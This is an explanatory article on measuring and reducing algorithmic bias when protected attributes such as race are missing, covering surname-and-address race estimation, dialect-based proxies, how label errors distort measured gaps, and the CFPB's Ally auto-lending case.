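# Debiasing with inferred group labels when protected attributes are unavailable

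## Why group labels are missing and how a model supplies them

Debiasing with inferred group labels is a family of machine learning techniques for measuring and then reducing a model's unequal treatment of social groups when no record shows which group each person belongs to. A second model predicts each person's group from a name, address, photograph or piece of text, and the prediction serves in place of the missing record. US health researchers developed the best-known version in the 2000s, and financial regulators and language software researchers have since adopted the idea.

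A company that uses a model to flag posts it scores as toxic on a social network may want to know whether the model flags harmless posts by Black users more often than harmless posts by White users. Its staff can read a sample of posts and decide which were harmless, but they can't look up each author's race because the accounts include only a username and perhaps a location. So the company uses a second model to infer from the posts whether each author is likely Black or likely White, then compares how often the harmless posts in each group were flagged.

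Race is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which law or ethics forbids discrimination. The moderation model is the *target model*, the model being examined. The model that predicts race, or something correlated with race such as dialect, is the *attribute predictor*, and each of its predictions is an *inferred label*. The benchmark for these predictions is the *self-reported label*, the group a person states when asked.

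### Gaps, and where debiasing acts

A gap is a difference between two groups in some rate, and the choice of rate matters. Here A is a person's group, Ŷ = 1 means the target model makes a positive decision, such as flagging a post or approving a loan, and Y = 1 means the case actually merits that decision, because the post is toxic or the borrower would repay. Three gaps recur in the literature.

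The demographic parity gap compares how often each group gets a positive decision at all:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The equal opportunity gap compares true positive rates, that is, positive decisions among people who merit them:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

The false positive rate gap compares positive decisions among cases that do not merit them:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

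Suppose Black users and White users each write 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are toxic in each group. The moderation model catches 800 toxic posts from each group, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. It also flags 900 harmless posts by Black users and 450 by White users, so the false positive rates are 10% and 5%, a gap of five percentage points. Overall, it flags 17% of posts by Black users and 12.5% of posts by White users, a demographic parity gap of 4.5 points. The company is asking about the false positive rate. A lender would more often look at the other two measures, because people want a positive decision from a lender. All three formulas include A, so the company cannot compute any of them without it.

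An engineer can try to shrink a gap between groups at three points. Before training the target model, they can reweight, remove or relabel training examples. During training, they can change the objective, for instance by adding a penalty that grows with the gap. After training, they can leave the model alone and change its decisions, for instance by setting a separate flagging threshold for each group. Standard methods of all three kinds need group labels for at least some people, and group-specific thresholds need a label for every person the model is applied to.

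### Why nobody holds the labels

In US lending, group labels are often missing because of the law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the act, also bars creditors from asking applicants for their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). The main exception is home loans, for which lenders must collect race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor the lenders. Creditors must also collect the information for some small-business loans, and any creditor may ask for it as part of a formal self-test if it tells applicants they need not answer. For car loans, credit cards and most other consumer credit, the lender generally has no record of these characteristics.

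Missing race data makes the ban on discrimination harder to enforce. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) traces how regulators used inferred race instead, most prominently in a series of car-lending cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned at the time whether guesses about race could justify actions with such large legal and financial consequences. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are now considering the same kind of inference to test insurers' models.

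In April 2026, however, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a practice that harms one group more than another without intent to discriminate. US lenders therefore have one fewer legal reason to look for gaps in their outcomes. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the amendments and lists none to the bar on asking about race. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), gives the effective date as July 21, 2026.

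Elsewhere, group labels are missing because the law restricts collecting them, people withhold them, or platforms do not ask for them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for handling missing labels, points to the European Union's data protection regulation, which restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. Job applicants in a field dominated by the other sex may leave their gender blank for fear of discrimination, and only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta, according to a figure cited in the survey. Social networks mostly do not ask for race, and many accounts use names that are plainly not real.

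Group labels are missing even more often from text scraped from the web, because the dataset usually includes no information about who wrote each post. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used a popular collection of tweets, 86,000 of which annotators had labeled as hateful, abusive or neither after seeing only the text. To find tweets whose authors had reported their race, the researchers had to use a separate dataset from 4,132 survey participants, which had no toxicity labels. Neither dataset had both race and toxicity labels for the same post, which are needed to calculate a false positive rate by race.

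### Race from a surname and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, estimates race from a person's surname and address, which nearly every lender, insurer and hospital has on file. Marc Elliott and colleagues published the method in 2008 and 2009. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (2023) lists later uses in studies of lending, policing, eviction and voter turnout. The clearest public account is the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), which describes how the agency built its own labels.

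The analyst begins with the surname. The Census Bureau lists 151,671 surnames that each have at least 100 holders, and gives the share of each surname's holders in six racial and ethnic groups. About 73% of people with the surname Smith report being non-Hispanic White and 22% non-Hispanic Black. These shares are the starting probabilities, P(r | s), the chance of race r given surname s.

Next, mapping software places the address in a small census area, usually a block group, or in a five-digit zip code if it cannot find the exact building. For each racial group r, the analyst then computes P(g | r), the share of that group's national population that lives in area g. This is easy to confuse with the share of the area's residents who belong to the group.

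Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the groups r′, so that the probabilities add up to one.

For example, suppose a surname's holders are half Black and half White, and a census tract is home to 0.01% of the country's Black population and 0.002% of its White population. BISG multiplies the surname share by the tract share for each group, which gives 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 for Black and 0.5 × 0.00002 = 0.00001 for White. It then divides the Black product by the sum of both, 0.00005 ÷ 0.00006, and estimates that a person with this surname in this tract is 83% likely to be Black.

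The probability comes out high even if Black residents are not a majority in that tract. On the national counts that the CFPB uses, about 27 million Black and 157 million White adults, the tract would hold about 2,700 Black adults and 3,100 White ones. But the surname shares already account for the relative size of the two populations. Because the country is mostly White, a surname split evenly between the two groups is much more common among Black Americans, and the tract holds five times as large a share of the Black population as of the White.

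The address can also lower the probability that a person is Black. The CFPB gives the example of someone named Smith in California, using the whole state in place of the small area. Only 6% of Black Americans live in California, compared with 28% of Hispanic Americans, so the probability that this person is Black falls from 22% to 17%, and the probability that they are Hispanic rises from under 2% to over 5%.

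The exact form of Bayes' rule uses P(g | r, s), the chance that a person of race r *and surname s* lives in area g. Nobody publishes that table for the whole country, so BISG substitutes P(g | r), which is correct only if surname and location are independent once race is known. In the CFPB's example, this assumption fails if Black people named Jones favour a certain neighbourhood more than Black people in general and more than people named Jones in general. It also fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other, which is common enough that Xin and colleagues call the assumption "often implausible in practice". *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites an analysis by Greengard and Gelman, who studied the resulting bias and proposed a correction that uses state voter files, where surname and location appear together.

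The CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applications because they include self-reported race. It excluded about 12% of the original 216,798 applications, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. Among the remaining 190,435, a randomly chosen Black applicant had a higher BISG probability of being Black than a randomly chosen applicant from the other groups 95% of the time. The correlation between the estimated probability and self-reported Black race was 0.40 with only the surname, 0.58 with only the address and 0.70 with both. The method is nearly useless for American Indian and Alaska Native applicants, for whom the corresponding correlation was 0.06.

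BISG gives each person six group probabilities rather than a label. The CFPB used these probabilities directly in its statistics, so two people who each have a 50% chance of being Black count as one Black person. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* states that BISG was not designed to assign race to an individual record. Many users assign individual labels anyway, either by taking the most probable group, as *Trends in medical debt in the United States* (2026) does with credit reports, or by accepting a group only if its probability is above a threshold such as 80%.

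Converting the probabilities into definite labels loses a lot of information. By the CFPB's counts, an 80% threshold would identify only 4,630 of the 11,871 applicants who reported being Black, about 39%, and would add 580 who did not. A debiasing method that requires one definite group per person works from labels like these, even though the underlying probabilities sort people well.

### First names

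The weak point of surnames is that Black and White Americans often share them. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) gives this as the main reason for BIFSG, Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding, which Voicu proposed in 2018: first names are often distinctive where surnames are not. The formula gains one factor, P(f | r), the share of people of race r who carry first name f:

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(f | r′) × P(g | r′)

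In the example above, the odds that the person is Black rather than White were five to one. If the person's first name is four times as common among White people as among Black people, the odds drop to five to four and the probability that the person is Black falls from 83% to 56%. If the name is instead twenty times as common among Black people, the odds become a hundred to one and the probability rises to 99%.

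The extra factor requires the further assumption that first name, surname and location are all independent of one another given race. It also requires first-name data, which the Census Bureau's surname list does not contain. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) gives the racial breakdown of 4,250 first names, compiled from mortgage applications. Such a list describes mortgage applicants, who are more likely to be White than the general population. In the CFPB's sample, 83% of applicants were White, compared with 67% of US adults.

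Other models don't need fixed lists. *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name* (2018) trains a neural network on the letters in names, so it can guess race and ethnicity even from a name that is on no list. The network's accuracy is 0.85 on names outside its training data. Image classifiers guess race or gender from a photograph. Large language models can guess from names or writing without special training for the task.

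### Dialect from the words of a post

The moderation company does not hold surnames or street addresses, so it cannot use them. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built an attribute predictor that, once trained, needs only the words of a message. They wanted to identify African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among Black Americans that has its own grammar, sounds and vocabulary.

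They had no tweets with dialect labels, so they used location instead. From an archive of 16 billion tweets sent in 2013, about 90 million had coordinates that matched a US census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people. After dropping retweets, messages with links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, they had 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users left. For each tweet, they looked up the percentages of local residents who were non-Hispanic White, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian, then averaged these four percentages over all of a user's tweets. They describe the result as a "rough proxy" for the demographics of the author and the neighbourhood.

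Next they fitted a topic model, a statistical model that treats each message as a mixture of several vocabularies. There were four vocabularies, or topics, one for each census group. The fitting procedure goes through the corpus word by word and reassigns each word w in message m by user u to a topic k with a probability proportional to

(N_wk + β/V) ÷ (N_k + β) × (N_mk + απ_uk) ÷ (N_m + α)

The left-hand fraction measures how typical the word is of the topic. N_wk is the number of times w currently belongs to topic k, N_k is the total number of words in that topic, and β/V, a small constant divided by the vocabulary size, keeps rare words from getting a probability of zero. The right-hand fraction measures how well the topic fits the message. N_mk is the number of the message's other words that belong to k, N_m is the total number of its other words, and π_uk is the census percentage for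 user u. The constant α sets how much weight the neighbourhood gets. Blodgett and colleagues chose α = 10, which has the same effect as adding ten words from the neighbourhood's mixture to every message. The tweets they sampled averaged 9.4 words, so the neighbourhood had about as much influence as the text during fitting.

After 300 passes, the topics had separated. A tweet from a heavily Black neighbourhood could still get a low score on the African American topic if its words were typical of other places, and one author could write differently in different messages. The model doesn't need coordinates for a new tweet, so it can be used on scraped text. It starts from an even mixture of the four topics and adjusts that mixture based on the tweet's words.

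A probability of 0.8 for the African American topic means that the model estimates about 80% of the message belongs to a vocabulary that people use disproportionately in Black neighbourhoods, not that the author has an 80% chance of being Black. The four topics also differ in how well they match the four groups. The "Asian" topic collected Spanish and other foreign words, and its correlation with the census share of Asian residents was only 0.29, while the other three topics reached 0.83 to 0.87 for their groups. Zhou and colleagues call this topic "other".

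There is good evidence that the African American topic picks up AAE. Blodgett and colleagues took 31 spellings that earlier linguists had tied to AAE pronunciation, such as *iont* for "I don't", and found 30 of them at least as common under this topic as under the rest. The habitual *be* of "I be tripping" was about twelve times as frequent in tweets from users with high scores as in the matching White-aligned tweets. But a very high score is not a sign of especially strong AAE, because the frequency of this and two other AAE constructions peaked at scores between 0.7 and 0.8 and fell above that, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter.

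Even a perfect dialect detector would not reliably identify race, because not all Black Americans speak AAE, those who do may not write it in every post, and some AAE speakers are not Black. If the company measures its false positive rate on posts that score high for AAE, it learns how the moderation model treats a dialect. That may be more useful to know when the wording itself causes the errors, and Wang and colleagues note that dialect can be the better category for auditing a toxicity classifier. But a legal audit could still require an answer about race, and the company's original question was about Black users, including those whose posts look like everyone else's.

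### What the labels are for

Once the company has inferred labels it can use them in different ways, and the literature does not always keep these apart.

Debiasing can use inferred group labels to decide which training examples get more weight, which predictions the training penalty compares, or which threshold applies to a post. Errors in these labels misdirect the correction, but somebody with self-reported labels for even a modest sample could still check afterwards whether the target model had improved for the people it was meant to help.

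Inferred labels can also be used only to estimate a gap between groups in an existing model's results, without changing the model. The CFPB's lending audits used them this way. An error in the estimate then affects what people believe about the model but not the model itself, and it may be enough to make a regulator open or close a case.

The same model's inferred labels can also be used for both debiasing and evaluation, which is common where no other labels exist. In one of their experiments, Zhou and colleagues gave the probabilities from the Blodgett model to a debiasing method to make the toxicity classifier rely less on dialect. They then measured success by the false positive rate on tweets that the same model had identified as AAE. They also compared how often the classifier flagged tweets by users with self-reported race.

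That last check matters because a predictor used for both debiasing and evaluation introduces the same errors into each. Suppose it labels most Black users who write in a White-aligned style as White. Debiasing then misses them because they aren't labeled as members of the group it is meant to help. The evaluation also counts their wrongly flagged posts as White, which raises the measured White false positive rate and makes the remaining gap look smaller than it is.

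## How errors in an inferred label change a measured gap

People who share an inferred label do not all belong to the same true group. Any rate an analyst calculates for them averages over a mixture of true groups, so a measured gap depends on who is in each mixture and how the target model treated them.

Suppose a site has 10,000 users, 2,000 in group A and 8,000 in group B. Its moderation model flags 30% of the A users and 10% of the B users, a true gap of 20 percentage points. The site's attribute predictor finds 70% of the A users and wrongly moves 5% of the B users into A, which gives this confusion matrix:

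| | Labeled A | Labeled B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly A | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Truly B | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 |

The predictor is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 users, so it is 90% accurate.

### Errors unrelated to the outcome

Assume for now that, within each true group, a user's label is unrelated to their chance of being flagged. The model flags 30% of A users and 10% of B users, whichever label they carry. Among the 1,800 people labeled A, it flags 420 A users and 40 B users, 25.6% of the total. Among the 8,200 labeled B, it flags 180 A users and 760 B users, or 11.5%. The measured gap is 14.1 points, about six points smaller than the true gap of 20.

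The same sum works for any number of groups. If n(k→j) is the number of people truly in group k whom the predictor puts in group j, and r(k) is the true rate for group k, then

measured rate for j = Σ n(k→j) × r(k) ÷ Σ n(k→j)

with both sums running over all the true groups k. Xin and colleagues derive this formula for the coefficients in a regression, the form in which a lending or insurance audit often reports its results. Each coefficient for an inferred group turns out to be a weighted mixture of the true group effects.

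With two groups, the result simplifies to

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of B users among those labeled A − share of A users among those labeled B)

In the example, the two shares are 400 ÷ 1,800 = 22.2% and 600 ÷ 8,200 = 7.3%, so 70.5% of the true gap remains. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) obtain the same expression for people in a single area who each receive the label of their most probable group. In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) derive an equivalent factor for gaps in true positive rates and show that it lies between zero and one. An analyst who knows the confusion matrix can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by the fraction that remains.

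All of this requires *outcome-independent errors*, meaning errors unrelated to the outcome within each true group. Epidemiologists call such errors non-differential misclassification when, for example, they misrecord who was exposed to a chemical. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that these errors usually bias an estimated effect towards zero.

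Outcome-independent errors shrink the measured gap less reliably when there are more than two groups. Suppose we add 1,000 users from a group C, 60% of whom the model flags, and the predictor labels 600 of them A and 400 C. There are now 2,400 people labeled A, and the model flags 820 of them, or 34.2%. The rate for those labeled B is still 11.5%, so the measured gap between A and B is 22.7 points. This exceeds the true gap, even though the errors are still outcome-independent, because the people mislabeled as A come from a group with a higher rate than A or B. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists multiple categories among the exceptions to the usual bias towards zero.

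### Errors that follow the outcome

The next example returns to the two-group case, except that the predictor now finds A users through features of their writing that also make the moderation model more likely to flag them. The model flags 36% of the A users whom the predictor finds and 16% of those it misses. The total is still 600 of the 2,000 A users, or 30%. The B users whom the predictor wrongly labels as A write in a similar way, and the model flags 20% of them. It flags 9.5% of the remaining B users, which keeps the overall B rate at 10%.

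Among the 1,800 people labeled A, the model now flags 504 A users and 80 B users, or 32.4%. Among those labeled B, it flags 96 A users and 720 B users, or 10.0%. The measured gap is 22.5 points, above the true gap of 20. The true rates and every cell of the confusion matrix are the same as before.

These *outcome-dependent errors* can also push the estimate down. If the model flagged 24% of the A users whom the predictor finds, 44% of the A users whom the predictor misses, and 4% of the B users whom the predictor moves, the measured gap would be 6.8 points.

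| Errors | Rate, labeled A | Rate, labeled B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the outcome | 25.6% | 11.5% | 14.1 points |
| People labeled A get more flags | 32.4% | 10.0% | 22.5 points |
| People labeled A get fewer flags | 19.6% | 12.8% | 6.8 points |

A site that knows only that its group predictor is 90% accurate cannot tell how far its measured gap is from the true gap, or in which direction. Knowing the full confusion matrix is not enough either, because the error also depends on the outcomes of the people in each cell.

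Awasthi and colleagues prove that the measured gap in true positive rates can be 100 points when the true gap is zero, even if the most accurate possible predictor infers the group labels. In their example, the target model decides on a single feature. Among the people who merit a positive decision, the predictor's labels correspond exactly to that feature, so everyone with one label gets a positive decision and nobody with the other label does.

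Two equally accurate predictors can give different measured gaps, even when their errors are independent of the outcome. Suppose groups A and B have 5,000 users each, with true rates of 30% and 10%, so the true gap is 20 points. A predictor that mislabels 10% of each group gives a measured gap of 16 points. One that mislabels 20% of A and nobody in B is also 90% accurate, but it gives a gap of 16.7 points. Awasthi and colleagues prove that with equal groups and a fixed number of outcome-independent errors, the measured gap is closest to the truth when the errors are split as unevenly as possible between the groups. A developer who wants a predictor that treats both groups alike would instead aim for an even split.

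### Assigning people to groups, or splitting them

BISG and similar methods produce probabilities, which analysts turn into a rate for each group in one of two standard ways. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out the errors of both in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

The *thresholded estimator* assigns a person to a group when their probability of belonging to it passes a cut-off q of at least 50%. It drops anyone whose probabilities all fall short, then calculates each group's rate as if the labels were true. The labels for the 1,800 and 8,200 people in the example could have come from such a rule.

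The *weighted estimator* counts each person fractionally, as the CFPB did. If p(i) is the probability that person i belongs to the group and Ŷ(i) is the target model's decision about them, coded 1 or 0 as before, the rate is

weighted rate = Σ p(i) × Ŷ(i) ÷ Σ p(i)

For the moderation model's false positive rate, both sums include only the harmless posts. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) gives the corresponding formula for false negative rates.

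Fractional counting avoids having to assign uncertain cases to a single group, but it doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Suppose the predictor in the example outputs probabilities instead of labels, giving each of the 1,800 people a 77.8% probability of being in A and each of the 8,200 a 7.3% probability. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, meaning that they match the actual share of people in A at each value. With outcome-independent errors, the weighted gap is 9.2 points, which is further from the true 20 than the 14.1 points from definite labels.

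The reason is that everyone with the same probability contributes in the same proportions to both groups' rates. Among the 1,800 people at 77.8%, the model flags A users three times as often as B users, but the estimator spreads these flags as though both had the same rate. Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, give the size of the error, with membership coded as 1 for people in the group and 0 for everyone else:

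weighted gap = true gap − average covariance of membership and outcome among people with the same probability ÷ variance of membership

The covariance is positive when members of the group get the outcome more often than other people with the same probability. In the example, the correction term is 10.8 points. The formula also holds for true and false positive rates if the analyst calculates every part using only the relevant cases and the probabilities are calibrated for those cases.

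The weighted estimator is exact if group membership and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxy data, such as surname and address. The condition for outcome-independent errors is different because it applies among people with the same true group. Chen and colleagues point out that the weighted estimator's condition holds automatically when the target model uses only information that the attribute predictor also has. A moderation model that uses only the text could meet this condition if the predictor's probabilities made full use of the same text. A lender that uses income and credit history usually would not, because surname and address leave out much of the information used in the decision.

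McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, argue that the condition will often fail for race, because race affects people's lives in ways that their name, address and other recorded characteristics do not capture. They also show that the weighted estimator always understates the gap in a common case, when one group has the higher rate at every combination of surname, location and other recorded characteristics.

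### Differences between areas and within them

Earlier studies of mortgage data found that BISG often exaggerated racial gaps, which seems to conflict with the arithmetic above, where label errors shrink the gap. Chen and colleagues explain the exaggeration with an imaginary lender and two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. The attribute predictor uses only where people live, so a 50% cut-off labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood advantaged and everyone in the low-income one disadvantaged.

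If the lender approves every high-income applicant and no low-income applicant, it approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, so the true gap is 40 points. The thresholded estimator gives a gap of 100 points because it compares one neighbourhood with the other. It counts the 30 disadvantaged people with approved loans as advantaged, and the 30 advantaged people without loans as disadvantaged.

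Chen and colleagues then suppose that the lender favours disadvantaged applicants within each neighbourhood. In the high-income area, it approves 80% of disadvantaged applicants and 70% of advantaged ones. In the low-income area, it approves 30% and 20% respectively. The true gap falls to 10 points, and the thresholded estimate is 46 points. The third row of this table reverses the preference, so the approval rate in each neighbourhood is ten points higher for advantaged applicants. The weighted estimates use the same neighbourhood shares as probabilities.

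| Lending policy | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone decides | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Disadvantaged applicants favoured within each area | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Advantaged applicants favoured within each area | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

The weighted estimator is wrong only when approval rates differ between groups within the same area, and it understates the gap when the advantaged group is approved more often than its neighbours. The thresholded estimator is also affected by differences between areas. Advantaged people are easiest to identify where they are concentrated, and if those areas are also richer, the people labelled advantaged have higher approval rates than the advantaged group as a whole.

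Chen and colleagues turn this into a set of conditions. The thresholded estimator overstates the gap if all four of these hold and at least one of the differences is more than zero:

- Among people labeled advantaged, those who are really disadvantaged have an approval rate at least as high as the others.
- Among people labeled disadvantaged, those who are really advantaged have an approval rate no higher than the others.
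- Advantaged people with the correct label have an approval rate at least as high as advantaged people with the wrong label or none.
- Disadvantaged people with the correct label have an approval rate no higher than disadvantaged people with the wrong label or none.

If all four comparisons run the other way, the measured gap understates the true one. This happens, for example, when there are two groups and the label errors don't depend on the outcome within each true group, because the errors then only mix the groups. When some conditions hold and others fail, the result depends on the size of each difference and the number of people involved. Both kinds of condition occur in the 22.5-point example, where group A has the higher rate. The A users the predictor finds get more flags than those it misses, which widens the measured gap. The B users it mislabels as A narrow the gap, but by less.

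This also reconciles Chen and colleagues with Chasalow and colleagues, who find that definite labels always shrink a gap. That finding applies within a single area and assumes that a person's name is unrelated to the outcome once race and area are known. When an analyst pools many areas, the differences between them can more than offset the shrinkage.

### Moving the cut-off

The thresholded estimate also depends on the cutoff the analyst picks. In a hypothetical example, four neighbourhoods have 1,000 applicants each, and the advantaged group makes up 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% of applicants. The lender approves 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of applicants in these neighbourhoods, regardless of group. It therefore approves 63% of advantaged applicants and 37% of disadvantaged ones, a true gap of 26 percentage points.

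With a 50% cut-off, everyone gets a label and the measured gap is 40 points. An 80% cut-off excludes the two mixed neighbourhoods, and comparing the other two gives a gap of 60 points. The stricter cut-off raises the accuracy of the remaining labels from 75% to 90% but makes the estimate of the gap worse. The weighted estimator has no cut-off and gives a gap of 26 points.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record each applicant's self-reported race. They estimated race from the census tract alone, because the public data omit surnames. The thresholded estimator overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. As the cut-off rose from 50% to 90%, the error tended to grow, and the share of applications without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%. The weighted estimator understated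 the same gaps, because most people lived in tracts where White applicants were approved more often than Black or Hispanic applicants. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the thresholded estimator could err in either direction.

Chen and colleagues attribute the 50% cut-off's smaller error to two opposing biases that happened to offset each other. An analyst without self-reported labels cannot tell whether that has happened, so these results don't show that the cut-off is generally safe. With the weighted estimator, by contrast, an analyst who has good reason to think that one group does better than its neighbours can at least tell the direction of the error.

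Definite labels can also make a small group seem smaller than it is. If every resident of a county has a 20% probability of being in A, a rule that assigns each person to the most probable group will put nobody in A, although a fifth of the residents belong there. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) prove in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* that this can happen even when the probabilities are calibrated. A commercial file for North Carolina undercounted African-American voters by 28.2%. The researchers attribute 11.9 percentage points of that undercount to this rule and the rest to errors in the probabilities. Requiring a high probability before assigning a label made the undercount worse.

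The usual margin of error does not reflect these errors. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, simulated replacing calibrated probabilities with the most probable group. In the main simulation, the resulting confidence interval was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true effect only 1% of the time. With several groups, the replacement distorted some comparisons much more than others.

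### When the sample does not match the population

The examples so far have assumed that the predictor's error rates and probabilities are right for the people it is applied to. In practice, a developer often trains and tests it on a different group of people. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, call such mismatches "often inevitable", since populations change and demographic data rarely cover every setting where the predictor is used.

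Suppose a second site adopts the predictor from the first example. It still labels 70% of A users and 5% of B users as A, and the true rates are still 30% in A and 10% in B. But only 500 of the second site's 10,000 users are in A. The predictor labels 350 A users and 475 B users as A, so most people with that label are in B. Even if the errors are independent of the outcome, the measured gap is 8.2 points, compared with 14.1 at the first site. The predictor's accuracy nevertheless rises to about 94%, because a larger share of users are in B and it labels 95% of them correctly.

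Probabilities have the same weakness. If half the residents of an area with a certain surname are in A, but A residents apply for loans half as often as B residents, a third of the applicants with that surname are in A. A method based on the census still gives each of them a 50% probability of being in A. McCartan and colleagues recommend replacing the national racial mix in BISG with that of the study population when it is known. This helps if the groups differ only in how often they appear in the data, but not if, for example, the A residents who apply also live in different places from those who don't.

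The outcome labels can also be unrepresentative, and a group may have very few truly negative cases from which to calculate its false positive rate. Suppose a dataset contains 500 posts by A authors and 2,000 by B authors, and its makers found the A posts by searching for abusive phrases. As a result, 480 of the A posts are toxic and only 20 are harmless. Of the B posts, 100 are toxic and 1,900 are harmless. The moderation model flags 6 of the 20 harmless A posts and 190 of the 1,900 harmless B posts, so the false positive rates are 30% for A and 10% for B.

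The figure for A is hardly usable, because a single post changes it by five points and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) shows the same instability in gaps in true positive rates by drawing 1,000 random test sets of 50, 100 or 200 labeled examples from each of four real datasets. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme a group's results must be, given its size, before a test can show a gap. For a group with only a few cases, even a very large difference may not be enough. Chance variation can also create an apparent gap, since two groups with identical true rates will rarely have identical measured rates. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) demonstrates that common summaries of the differences between groups are biased because they ignore this variation.

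Inferred labels make the problem worse, because a predictor can look reliable across a whole dataset and still be nearly useless for the cases that a particular rate depends on. With the same error rates as before, the predictor labels 450 posts A, and 350 of these, or 78%, are by A authors. But of the 109 harmless posts it labels A, only 14, or 13%, are by A authors. The measured false positive rates are 12.6% for A and 10.1% for B, a gap of 2.5 points, while the true gap in the dataset is 20 points.

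The skew also affects other measures. If the model flags 90% of toxic posts from each group, it flags 88% of all A posts and 14% of all B posts, a demographic parity gap of 74 points. If only 5% of A posts were toxic, as with B posts, the same model would have a gap of 19 points. A target model trained on these posts might also learn to treat any sign of A authorship as evidence of toxicity, since nearly every A post in its training data was toxic.

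Even the 20 harmless A posts may be unusual, because they contain phrases that the dataset's makers searched for. If the model flags 30% of harmless A posts with such phrases and 8% of those without, and only 5% of harmless A posts on the live site contain such a phrase, the false positive rate for A posts on that site is about 9%.

With a hundred times as many posts in the same proportions, the confidence interval around A's 30% would shrink to about two points on either side, but the gap measured with the inferred labels would still be 2.5 points.

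## The case for using inferred labels as they are

Defenders of inferred labels can accept all of this arithmetic and still ask what an auditor should do instead. A car lender that is not allowed to record race and declines to estimate it has no figure for the racial gap, and an unmeasured gap is easy to treat as zero. The CFPB's *Preventing illegal discrimination in auto lending* describes a lender that wants to check whether women pay more than comparable men. The lender has no record of sex, but it can calculate the probability that each borrower is a woman from the Social Security Administration's published counts of first names by sex and birth year.

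Defenders also stress that these estimates are used to calculate totals. An analyst who adds up probabilities over thousands of borrowers makes no decision about any one of them, and many of the individual errors cancel out. In its mortgage sample, the CFPB estimated the Black share of applicants at 7.5%, compared with 6.2% by self-report, and the Hispanic share at 6.1%, compared with 5.8%. Surnames alone would have put the Black share at 10.0%. The remaining errors probably arise because BISG starts from the whole US population, and mortgage applicants are more likely to be White than that population.

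Finally, a rough estimate may be good enough to decide where to investigate. If a lender's inferred gap is large, an examiner can check the loan files, and a false alarm wastes some staff time. The CFPB described statistics based on estimated race as "only one factor" in its reviews. This argument depends on the inferred gap being in the right direction most of the time, and it weakens as the consequences of the estimate become more serious.

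### The Ally case

Ally Bank bought car loans that dealers had arranged. It set an interest rate for each borrower and let the dealer add a markup. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department alleged that Black borrowers had paid on average 0.29 percentage points more in markup than White borrowers, with somewhat smaller differences for Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Ally's files did not record race, so the agencies estimated it with BISG. Ally agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and an $18 million penalty.

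Congress and the industry wanted to know how the CFPB had calculated its figures. According to Auto Finance News' *CFPB Clarifies Proxy Methodology, Responds to Senators on Disparate Impact*, the agency sent two senators a letter describing how it combined surnames with locations. In 2014 it published its full method and code so that lenders could run the same calculation on their own loans. The law firm Orrick (2014) pointed out that the paper omitted which controls the CFPB used to make borrowers comparable and how large a price difference counted as a violation. Lenders would have needed both details even if every borrower's race had been recorded.

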